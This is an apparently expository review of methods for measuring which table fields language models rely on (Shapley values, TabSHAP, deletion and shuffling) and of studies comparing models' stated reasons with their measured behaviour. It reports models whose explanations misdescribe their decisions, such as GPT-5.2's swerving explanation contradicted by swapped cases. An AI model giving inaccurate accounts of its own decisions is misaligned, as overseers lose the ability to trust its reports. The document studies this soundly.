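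φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other fields, |*S*| is the number of fields in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction from only those fields.

Suppose there are only two fields, missed payments and debt. The predicted chance of repaying is 0.80 with neither field, 0.50 with missed payments, 0.60 with debt and 0.35 with both. Missed payments lowers the prediction by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −0.275. Debt's is −0.175. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.80 to 0.35. The method therefore divides the difference between this prediction and a starting point among the fields.

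Exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of fields. There are 32 combinations of the lender's five fields, but about 2.1 million combinations of 21 fields, so evaluators usually sample. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues did this for four small open models on three financial tables, with 250 rows from each. They used SHAP, a widely used package for estimating Shapley values, and took the probabilities the models stated. Instead of deleting a field, they replaced its value with values from five typical rows. They put the cost at:

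calls per row ≈ orders sampled × (fields + 1) × typical rows

For the loan table, this is 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per row, or 110,000 per model. This may be an underestimate, because the paper also gives a rule that each order needs about twice as many evaluations as there are fields, which would mean about 840 calls per row.

The table below compares the cost of the four methods for 200 applicants, with one applicant per prompt. Repeat runs would multiply these figures.

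| Method | Question | Calls with 5 fields | Calls with 21 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a field from every row | How much does performance depend on having this field? | 1,200 | 4,400 |
| Change one value (three new values per field) | Would this edit change this applicant's prediction? | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Shuffle a column (five shuffles) | How much does it matter that applicants have their own values? | 5,200 | 21,200 |
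| Shapley values (exact, by deletion) | How much of the prediction does each field account for? | 6,400 | About 419 million |

### TabSHAP

Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, adapt the Shapley approach to language models that read serialised tables. Methods made for ordinary text often remove one token at a time, which could turn "age:50" into "age:0" or leave a name without a value. TabSHAP always removes the name and value together. It works as follows:

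1. Give the model the full row and read the probabilities of its ten most likely next tokens.
2. Add up the probabilities of different spellings of each label, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescale them so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1.
3. Remove each field on its own, then remove random combinations of fields, up to 800 combinations per row.
4. Measure how similar each new distribution over the labels is to the original one.
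5. For each field, subtract the average similarity without the field from the average similarity with it.
6. Shift the results so that the lowest is 0, and rescale them to add up to 1.

Step 4 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. After rescaling, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose removing debt moves applicant 17's probability of "repay" from 0.38 to 0.60. The label flips, but the divergence is only 0.035. If another applicant's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the label stays the same, but the divergence is 0.083. TabSHAP therefore detects changes in confidence that a flip rate misses, but it can give a low score to changes that matter a lot to the applicant. It also doesn't record whether a field made "repay" more or less likely.

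The method needs token probabilities. Estimating them from ten answers to each of 800 prompts would take 8,000 calls for one row.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their scores only approximate Shapley values. A more practical problem is that the last step makes the scores add up to 1, so a model that hardly responds to any field can get the same scores as one that responds strongly. The scores can therefore rank the fields within a row but not measure how much the model relies on the row as a whole.

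To test TabSHAP, Chaudhary and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Adult and a heart disease table. They then deleted fields one by one and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. The probability fell faster when they followed TabSHAP's ranking than when they followed a random order or a ranking from XGBoost. This is good evidence that TabSHAP finds the fields whose deletion affects this model most. But the ranking came from deleting fields, so the test doesn't show whether the same fields would matter most under a different kind of edit.

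### Fields that carry the same information

Suppose the lender adds a credit score that it calculates entirely from missed payments. The model labels 40 applicants "default" because both fields look bad, and either one would be enough. Removing either field alone flips no predictions, but removing both flips all 40. Two fields can therefore each have a flip rate of zero and together determine every "default" in the table.

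Evaluators can address this by removing related fields as a group. Li and colleagues mention this option in a footnote but publish scores only for single fields. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, either by meaning (such as all fields about past repayment) or by how closely the columns are related in the data. Testing every pair is practical with five fields, which form ten pairs, but much harder with 21, which form 210.

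*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make scores for individual inputs fail, while scores for groups can succeed.

The same difficulty arises with text. In *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) split Wikipedia passages into three parts and checked which parts were enough for a model to answer a question. They then masked a fifth of the words at a time in each of those parts. In 28 of the 177 cases where GPT-4o could answer from at least one part, they found no group of words whose masking made the answer wrong. By their count, the method takes 16 calls regardless of passage length, because the number of groups is fixed. An evaluator with a 60-column table could start with ten groups of six columns and split up only the groups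 that matter.

Shapley values split the credit between duplicate fields, so missed payments and credit score would each get half. This is better than giving both zero, but if the lender had ten versions of the same information, each would get a tenth and could look unimportant.

Shuffling one of two columns that carry similar information creates contradictory records, such as a perfect credit score next to four missed payments. The result depends on which field the model follows when the two disagree. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on either field.

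### Why association is no answer key

The field with the strongest statistical association with the label is not necessarily the one a good model relies on most, so those associations can't be used to check a reliance ranking. Missed payments, for example, might have the strongest association with default without being the field a good model relies on most. MONK-1, one of the artificial tables in STaDS, illustrates this. It has the same 432 rows as MONK-2, but its label is 1 if a1 = a2 or a5 = 1. Fields a1 and a2 have three possible values each, and a5 has four. The other three fields are irrelevant.

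Whatever the value of a1, a2 matches it in a third of the rows, and a5 is 1 in a quarter of the rest. The share of rows with label 1 is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 for every value of a1, so knowing a1 alone doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of a2. But the label is always 1 when a5 is 1 and is 1 only a third of the time otherwise, so a5 is the only field individually associated with the label.

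An ideal predictor applies the rule when it has all the fields, so it is always right, and makes the best possible guess when a field is missing.

- **Without a1:** it is right in the quarter of rows where a5 is 1. In the other three-quarters, it should guess 0, which is right two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Removing a2 has the same effect.
- **Without a5:** it is right in the third of rows where a1 and a2 match. In the others, it should guess 0, which is right three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.833, a loss of 0.167.

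So the two fields with no association matter more to this predictor's accuracy than the one field that has an association. Removing a1 and a2 together also lowers accuracy by 0.25, no more than removing one of them, because each is useless without the other. The losses from removing single fields therefore don't add up to the loss from removing them as a group.

The other methods give different figures for the same predictor. When a field is shuffled, the predictor keeps applying the rule to the shuffled values. Shapley values divide the predictor's total accuracy gain of 0.5 over guessing among the fields, with *v*(*S*) being its accuracy when it has only the fields in *S*.

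| Measure | a1 | a2 | a5 | Each other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | None | None | Yes | None |
| Accuracy lost by removal | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling (approximate) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Shapley value for accuracy | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0 |

Removal and shuffling rank a1 and a2 first, while Shapley values rank a5 first, because a5 is useful on its own and a1 and a2 are useful only as a pair. None of these rankings is wrong. Single-value edits also miss the label's dependence on these fields in the 36 rows where a1 equals a2 and a5 is 1, because changing any one value leaves the label at 1.

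Li and colleagues rank the fields by their association with the label and compare this ranking with the leave-any-out ranking. They warn that association isn't the same as reliance, but they describe three pairs of model and table as showing "significant positive decision faithfulness" because the two rankings agree. One is DeepSeek-Llama-8B on MONK-1, with a rank correlation of 0.845 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Without examples, that model got 50.7% of the labels right, which is about chance. The ideal predictor's correlation would be only 0.14.

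A trained classifier can't provide a correct field ranking to check against either. Chaudhary and colleagues used XGBoost's ranking on Adult as a "proxy ground truth" and found a rank correlation of about 0.65 with TabSHAP's. AlMarri and colleagues compared their models' Shapley values with LightGBM's and found almost no agreement, with averages of 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for expiring licences on a different rank correlation measure. The results may differ because Chaudhary and colleagues trained their language model on the table's labels, while AlMarri and colleagues used models without such training. In either case, disagreement is evidence that the two models use the fields differently, and doesn't mean that either model's measurement is wrong.

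### The edit is part of the measurement

Removing the number of missed payments from the prompt does more than withhold that information. The model may predict as if the applicant had missed none, or as if someone had left the number out for a reason.

Suppose a model labels an applicant "default" if they have missed two or more payments, as 40 of the 200 applicants have, and "repay" otherwise. If the evaluator deletes the field, the model treats every applicant as having missed no payments and labels them all "repay", so the flip rate is 20%. If the evaluator instead writes "missed payments: unknown", the model treats the unknown value as a sign of risk and labels everyone "default", so the flip rate is 80%. Both figures are correct, but they depend on how the field was removed, so neither is the single measure of the model's reliance on missed payments.

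Replacing a value avoids leaving a gap in the record but can create an unlikely applicant. Shuffling debt might give someone who earns 9,000 a year a debt of 60,000, and the model may respond to that strange combination. The evaluator can reduce this problem by exchanging debts only between applicants with similar incomes, but the test then measures only what debt contributes to the prediction beyond income.

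The choice of edit also limits comparisons between studies. Chaudhary and colleagues omit fields, while AlMarri and colleagues fill in values from typical rows, so a field could score high in one study and low in the other even with the same model and table. Evaluators should state the edit with each result, for example "deleting missed payments changes 20% of labels". If a field ranks high under both deletion and replacement, the evaluator can be more confident that the ranking doesn't depend on how the model handles a missing field.

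### What Shapley values can't tell an applicant

Shapley values can mislead people, who often interpret them as advice about what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a higher income may not improve the prediction even if income has a positive value, and that moving house may change the prediction even if postcode has a value of zero.

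Suppose two models predict an applicant's chance of repaying from income alone. Both give one applicant a 0.60 chance and give other applicants an average of 0.50, so income gets a value of +0.10 in both. But a small increase in income could raise the applicant's predicted chance in one model and lower it in the other. The value compares the applicant with other people, who may have very different incomes, so it needn't reflect how the prediction changes near the applicant's own income.

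The theorem covers any method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of comparison cases. Second, if a model is a sum of separate effects, one for each field, each field's score must depend only on that field's effect. Exact Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals.

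The theorem also has two conditions:

- The field must be able to take many values around the applicant's own, and some comparison cases must lie outside the range of the edit. Income would normally qualify, but a yes-or-no field would not.
- The possible models must be varied enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. If the evaluator knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, the theorem doesn't apply, and Shapley values give the right answer.

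Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether a small rise in income helps or hurts has a limited guarantee of being correct. Its guaranteed rate of correct answers for models where the rise helps, plus its guaranteed rate for models where the rise hurts, can't exceed 100%. A coin toss already reaches that total, because it is right half the time in each case. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of fields, so grouping does not solve this particular problem.

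This is a worst-case result, and the scores might work better on models produced by real training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small neural networks on each of five public tables, including one of credit approvals. They checked whether the scores could predict what happened when they changed a value by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Some simpler methods, which use only small changes around the row, did much better on some of the tables, but there was no way to know in advance where they would work.

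The experiments didn't include language models. But knowing that a model is a language model rules out very little about how it responds to income, so the theorem is a good reason not to base advice to applicants on the model's Shapley values. The theorem doesn't cover TabSHAP or leave-any-out scores, because they don't add up in the way it requires. That doesn't make them reliable for this purpose, since neither tests a small change in income.

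Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose asking a precise question and testing it directly with many queries. In their example, a model has ten inputs and its output can't change faster than its inputs do. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of cases where changing the inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Most of these queries are needed to search combinations of the ten inputs. For one input, their formula gives a detection rate of 92% with five queries.

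These guarantees don't transfer directly to a language model. Nobody knows a limit on how sharply its output can change with its input, and one extra digit can flip a label. Its answers may also vary between identical runs, so a single changed answer could be a false alarm.

The lender can avoid the first problem when the possible values form a short list. If its applicants come from 40 postcodes, it can run applicant 17 with each one and repeat the runs to check for random variation. If the label changes consistently for some postcodes, the prediction depends on postcode. If the label never changes, postcode doesn't affect it for applicant 17 with the other four fields as they are, but might if the debt were smaller.

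## Comparing the model's stated reasons with its behaviour

Once the lender has measured which fields change the model's labels, it can ask the model which fields mattered and compare the two rankings. The comparison works only if the question is about the model, such as "Which fields changed your labels?" "Which fields predict default?" is a question about borrowers. If a model labels applicants mainly by postcode, "missed payments" may still be the right answer to that question, and an evaluator who checks the answer against flip rates will mistake a correct statement about lending for a false one about the model.

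### The question in the STaDS prompt

In STaDS, Li and colleagues score the model's stated ranking of the fields as a claim about the model, although their prompt is about the data. They describe the ranking as the fields the model believes were most influential for its decision. But they prompt the model to use its understanding of the dataset to rank the fields "in order of their importance for predicting the target variable". In the breast cancer table, that variable is whether the cancer came back, so the question is about patients.

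The rest of the prompt makes the mismatch worse. In the printed example, the ranking prompt includes every row's true label, which the zero-shot prediction prompt leaves out, and omits the model's own predictions. A model can give a good answer by looking for fields that correlate with the labels in the table, even if it used none of those fields when predicting.

In the zero-shot test, Llama3-3B gave every breast cancer patient the same label, so differences between patients' fields never affected the label. When asked to rank the fields, it put tumour size first and the number of affected lymph nodes second. That ranking is medically sensible, and four other models also put tumour size first, but it can't describe how Llama3-3B labelled these patients.

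The lender could write: "Suppose I delete one field from every row and ask you to label these 200 applicants again. Rank the five fields by how many of your labels would change." This prompt specifies the edit, so the evaluator can compare the model's ranking directly with the flip rates. The evaluator should ask several times, listing the fields in a different order each time, because a model without information about its own behaviour may copy the order in the prompt.

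### Spearman's rank correlation

Li and colleagues compare the stated and measured rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If *m* is the number of fields, and *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* are field *i*'s positions in the two rankings, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*)² ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. The short formula for it assumes no ties, so when fields tie, the evaluator should give each of them the average of their positions and calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions.

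Suppose the lender's model ranks the fields as debt, missed payments, income, years in job, postcode. Ranked by flip rate, the order is missed payments, postcode, debt, income, years in job. The positions differ by 2 for debt, 1 each for missed payments, income and years in job, and 3 for postcode. The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96 ÷ 120 = 0.2. Postcode, the field the lender worries about most, contributes 9 of the 16. But the coefficient would fall just as much if the model had misplaced a harmless field by three positions, so the evaluator should always look at the rankings themselves.

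### Stated, measured and statistical importance

Li and colleagues also rank the fields by normalised mutual information, which measures how much information one field alone gives about the label. Comparing the three rankings in pairs gives three correlations for each model and table. These are the results for Adult, the census table with 14 fields.

| Model | Stated and measured (published p-value) | Stated and statistical | Measured and statistical |
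|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 0.552 (0.098) | 0.394 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.253 (0.383) | 0.477 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.240 (0.409) | 0.301 | −0.187 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.015 (0.958) | 0.240 | −0.618 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.045 (0.894) | 0.436 | −0.182 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.167 (0.668) | 0.350 | 0.481 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.336 (0.240) | 0.121 | −0.415 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.545 (0.083) | −0.509 | 0.235 |
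| Gemma-1B | No usable ranking | No usable ranking | −0.165 |

None of the correlations in the first column is significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues take the negative correlations for Mistral-7B and Llama3-3B as evidence that these models rely on different fields from the ones they name, but unrelated rankings of this length would often produce similar values.

Across all 15 tables and nine models, the correlation between stated and measured importance averages about 0.06. The average is about 0.22 between stated and statistical importance, and 0.03 between measured and statistical importance. Li and colleagues conclude that models "explain like statisticians" but don't act on the patterns they describe. The statistician-like explanations are partly a result of the prompt, which supplied the labels and asked which fields predict the outcome, so a good answer should have ranked the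 fields much as the statistical measure did.

The clearest examples come from the Pima diabetes table, which has eight fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B ranked the fields in orders that correlate with the statistical ranking at 0.976, 0.905 and 0.857, respectively. The same rankings correlate with the models' measured reliance on the fields at only 0.429, −0.095 and −0.429. The models could clearly identify which fields are associated with diabetes, but they were not asked which fields they had used.

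### Perfect agreement on four fields

Some of the published p-values are too small. On the Iris dataset, which has four fields, three models' stated rankings exactly match the statistical ranking, with a published p-value of 0.000. Four fields can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match exactly one time in 24 and would be exactly reversed equally often. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 24, or 0.083, and no result on four fields can be significant at the 5% level.

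The published p-values match a common approximation based on the t distribution, which is reasonable for long rankings but not for short ones. With four fields, it gives a p-value of 1 − |ρ|, so a correlation of 0.8 gets 0.200, while the exact two-sided value is 0.333. This affects the study's assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stated and measured importance on Iris have a correlation of 0.8. Li and colleagues cite that agreement, along with the model's high accuracy, as a sign of "genuine concept understanding", but one in six random rankings would agree at least as well.

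| Fields ranked | Possible orders | Exact p-value for perfect agreement | Smallest correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.333 | None |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | None |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 40,320 | Below 0.001 | 0.738 |
| 14 | About 87 billion | Below 0.001 | About 0.54 |

A correlation may cover fewer fields than the dataset has, because it includes only those the model named. Mistral-7B has a correlation of 1.000 on MONK-1, with a published p-value of 0.000. MONK-1 has six fields, but the p-value printed beside Mistral's other correlation implies that the model ranked only three. A random ranking of three fields has a one-in-six chance of being in the right order.

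The study reports p-values for 130 correlations between stated and measured importance and marks 16 as significant. If every ranking were random, about six or seven would pass the 5% threshold. With exact p-values, four of the 16 would no longer be significant, leaving eight positive and four negative correlations. Twelve is still more than chance would normally produce, but the correlations aren't independent because they share tables and models.

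A field that makes the model less accurate goes to the bottom of the leave-any-out ranking, however much the model relies on it. Even a significant negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that the model's stated reasons misdescribe its behaviour.

### When the measured ranking is mostly noise

A low correlation can come from a false statement or from a bad measurement of reliance. STaDS happens to include a result that separates the two. On MONK-2, seven of the nine models have the same correlation between stated and statistical importance, 0.030. Most likely, all seven gave the same ranking, perhaps just the order of the columns. Yet the correlations between their stated importance and measured reliance range from −0.771 for Gemma-1B to 0.886 for Llama3-8B, and the paper marks the latter as significant. If the stated rankings are identical, all of this variation comes from differences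 in measured reliance.

Tied scores may explain some of the disagreement between the stated and measured rankings of fields. Llama3-3B returned no usable labels for the car table, so its accuracy was zero with every field present, and its leave-any-out scores have a standard deviation of 0.00. Its reported correlation is still −1.000, over the two fields it named. If all the scores were equal, the software's ordering of tied fields determined the measured ranking.

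There is a standard formula for how much measurement error lowers a correlation. The reliability of a measurement is the correlation between two independent attempts at it, and:

expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the stated ranking × reliability of the measured ranking)

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations under simple assumptions about the errors, and a good approximation for rank correlations. Suppose the true accuracy losses of a table's fields have a standard deviation of 0.01, and each measured loss has a standard error of 0.014, equivalent to two changed labels in 100. The reliability is 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.014²), or 0.34. A model whose statements matched its true reliance perfectly and never varied would then score about √0.34, or 0.58, rather than 1. On Adult, GPT-4.1-mini's measured losses had a standard deviation of only 0.01 including the error,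 so its maximum possible score may have been close to zero. Its correlation of −0.015 is therefore almost no evidence about whether its statement was true.

The lender can estimate the reliability by splitting its 200 applicants into two halves and calculating each field's flip rate in both. If the two sets of flip rates correlate at 0.5, the reliability for all 200 is 2 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the highest correlation to expect is about 0.82. This estimate is rough with only five fields, so the lender should repeat it over many random splits. It should also recalculate ρ on resampled applicants. If the lender will only ever use these five fields, the spread of the resulting values is more useful than a p-value, which treats the stated ranking as one drawn at random.

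### Asking for directions instead of ranks

AlMarri and colleagues ask the model whether each numeric field's impact is positive, neutral or negative, rather than asking it to rank the fields. They ask once with a short explanation (a rationale) and once without. They then compare the answers with the direction of each field's Shapley values. This direction is positive if the correlation between the field's values and its Shapley values is above 0.1, negative if it is below −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

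They used three tables:

- **Bankruptcy:** 7,027 Polish companies, of which 3.9% went bankrupt within a year, with 20 numeric fields.
- **Loan repayment:** 79,206 loans, of which 80.3% were repaid, with 12 numeric fields.
- **Licence expiry:** 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong, of whom 2.1% did not renew their licence within a month, with 15 numeric fields.

The table shows the percentage of fields for which the stated and measured directions agreed, first without a rationale and then with one.

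| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence expiry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 / 65.0 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 33.3 / 40.0 | 50.0 / 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 / 30.0 | 41.7 / 58.3 | 60.0 / 53.3 | 45.6 / 47.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.0 / 30.0 | 33.3 / 25.0 | 26.7 / 33.3 | 25.0 / 29.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 / 20.0 | 25.0 / 58.3 | 26.7 / 33.3 | 28.9 / 37.2 |

AlMarri and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 33%, because there are three possible answers. They conclude that language models can't identify a field's impact without examples. This is fair for Qwen and probably for Mistral, but too strong for Gemma, which got 27 of 47 fields right with a rationale, when guessing would get about 16. The benefit of a rationale is also less consistent than they suggest. Including a rationale raised all four averages, but agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations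 of model and table, and the total gain was nine fields out of 188.

The 33% chance level is also uncertain. It is correct for a model that guesses evenly among the three answers, but if half of the fields have a positive measured direction, a model that always answers "positive" scores 50% even though its answers don't depend on its behaviour. AlMarri and colleagues recommend that future work report a measure that corrects for this, such as Cohen's kappa, though they don't calculate one.

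The prompt asks the model what impact the field "will have on the classification task". Like the STaDS prompt, this isn't clearly about the model's own predictions. "Positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is bankruptcy, so higher profits should have a negative impact. But a model could easily answer "positive" because profits are good for a company or useful for the classification.

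The models may have taken "positive" to mean good for the company, not a higher probability of bankruptcy. This could explain the paper's two most striking examples, in which Qwen and Mistral answered "positive" for their most influential bankruptcy field although its Shapley values fell steeply as the field rose. AlMarri and colleagues similarly suggest that words like "cash" and "profit" in field names influence the answers. In the loan task, the positive class is repayment, which is also the good outcome. Agreement with a rationale was 52% there, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. Loan fields are also more familiar than accounting ratios, so the difference is only weak evidence for this explanation. To remove the ambiguity, the evaluator could ask, "If this number were higher, would the probability of bankruptcy that you give go up, go down or stay the same?"

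The measured direction also has a weakness, because it depends on correlation, which ignores the size of an effect. If a field moves the predictions by a thousandth of a percentage point but always in the same direction, the study counts it as positive or negative, and a model that sensibly answers "neutral" is marked wrong. But this can't explain all the disagreements, because they were also common among the three most influential fields.

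### Rules for points on a plane

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 artificial tasks in which each case is a point on a plane and the classes form shapes such as stripes, spirals, rings and checkerboards. Each prompt contained 160 labelled points and 40 points to label. The model had to return its 40 labels, an explanation of the rule it used, and the same rule as a short line of code. Running the code draws the boundary defined by the stated rule.

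They then judged the predictions and the stated rule by eye against the true shape:

| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The stated rule was therefore wrong about the data in 14 tasks. A rule can be wrong about the data and still describe the model's predictions accurately. Suppose the true pattern is a checkerboard, but the model labels everything above a diagonal line 1 and everything below it 0, and states exactly that rule. Its predictions and its rule are both wrong about the data, but the rule matches the predictions exactly. The ten tasks where both the predictions and the rule were wrong could include many cases like this, or none. Only the four tasks in the middle row are good evidence of a mismatch, because a rule that doesn't fit the data can't accurately describe predictions that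 do. These categories don't fully support the paper's summary that the model either admits it will guess or states rules its own predictions don't follow.

Garnelo and Czarnecki had already collected the data they needed to test the stated rules directly. They could have applied each rule to the 40 points and counted how often it gave the same label as the model. Comparing accuracy can't replace this count, because with two classes, a rule and the model could each be correct on 24 of the 40 points and agree on anywhere from eight to all 40.

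Requiring the model to state its method as a short formula in two coordinates may also have caused some of the failures. In a separate test on the same 20 tasks, the model agreed on 91.0% of the points with a method that copies the label of the nearest example. If the model labelled points in roughly that way here too, no such formula could describe its method well. The evaluator could instead let the model describe its method in words and have someone else apply the description.

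### Simulatability: does the explanation help an observer?

An explanation can be useful even if the model can't rank its fields. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a case, such as a patient's record, and collect its answer and explanation.
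2. Find another real case in the table that differs in at most two fields.
3. Ask a second model to predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. It sees the original case and answer both times.
4. Give the new case to the first model and check the two predictions.

The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

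gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer who knows only that the lender's model labelled applicant 17 "default" can predict its label for a similar applicant 80% of the time. If reading the explanation raises this to 86%, the gain is 30%, because the observer's error rate falls by 6 of the original 20 percentage points. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

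Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven tables. The tables cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five models, including some of the 18 tested, acted as observers. Using real cases avoids the impossible patients that artificial edits can create, and changing two fields at once can reveal combinations that single edits miss.

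On average, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (gains of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average gain was highest on the diabetes table (42.8%) and lowest on the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger Qwen models consistently did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

A gain of 100% is impossible when a model doesn't always give the same answer. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose actual gain was 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the gap between each model's actual gain and 100%.

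Some explanations also mislead observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and it preferred not to act. But when the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

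The tables give little support for the idea that misleading explanations generally come from models hiding their social biases, though examples like this suggest it. In the income table, highly misleading explanations were not noticeably more common when the two people differed in sex, race or age. They were 40% to 60% more common when the two differed in education (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues think the main cause is that models have trouble describing how they use the fields most relevant to the task. A lender can't conclude from this that postcode is safe, because the result is an average over many models and none of the tables is about lending.

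### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. For example, an explanation which states that high blood sugar suggests diabetes will improve the observer's predictions about almost any competent model. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, using the three strongest models in each family.

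| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation was better than a borrowed one in all five families, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all exclude zero. This is evidence that explanations contain something specific to the model. But a borrowed explanation provides about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the observers learned wasn't specific to the model. The difference of two to four points is therefore a better guide to how much the explanations reveal about the particular model than the full gain of up to 36.5%, which measures how useful the explanations are.

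Mayne and colleagues go too far when they write that external methods can't replicate this advantage. The other models were explaining their own answers, which happened to be the same as the first model's, and not the first model's behaviour. A fairer comparison would give another model a few hundred of the first model's decisions and have it explain how the first model decides. That explanation might well be better than the model's own, and the lender could easily arrange the comparison.

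### Training in the answer

All of these studies have to infer what the model relied on, using deleted fields, Shapley values or answers to similar cases. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to use known attribute weights and then asked them to report those weights. Mayne and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which further training made models better at reporting information about themselves.

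Suppose the lender trained a model on thousands of invented decisions in which years in job counts five times as much as missed payments and income doesn't count at all. It would then ask, in a new prompt without any of those decisions, how much weight the model gives each field. This is a stronger test than the others for several reasons:

- The evaluator chose the weights, so the measured side has no sampling error to lower the correlation and doesn't depend on how someone removed a field.
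- Weights chosen at random needn't agree with common sense. A model that answers from general knowledge about lending will put missed payments first and be wrong.
- The evaluator can compare numbers as well as ranks, and can repeat the exercise with many sets of weights. Five fields and 40 sets give 200 comparisons instead of a single ranking of five.

The evaluator still has to check that the training worked. If the model learned to weight years in job only twice as heavily as missed payments, "five times" is the wrong answer to score it against, so the lender should first estimate the weights from the model's decisions on new applicants. The lender should also ask the version of the model from before training the same questions, to see how many weights it happens to get right from general knowledge.

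A good result would show that a model can report weights like these, but not that it does so for habits from its original training. Those habits may be more complicated than a weighted sum, and the model may have learned common explanations for them that it could give instead of the true ones. The method also changes the model, so it tests what models of that kind can do, not whether the lender's existing system explains itself correctly.

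### Where the findings conflict

The studies ask different questions and check the replies against different things.

| Study | What the model has to say | What the evaluator checks it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which fields predict the outcome | Accuracy lost when each field is deleted | Average correlation of about 0.06 |
| AlMarri and colleagues | Whether a field has a positive, neutral or negative impact | Direction of the field's Shapley values | 25.0% to 57.2% agreement |
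| Garnelo and Czarnecki | The rule it used | The true pattern in the data | Rule wrong in 14 of 20 tasks |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why it gave one answer | Its answers to similar cases | 11.0% to 36.5% of the observers' errors removed |
| Plunkett and colleagues | How much weight it gives each attribute | Weights the researchers trained in | Not comparable with the other rows |

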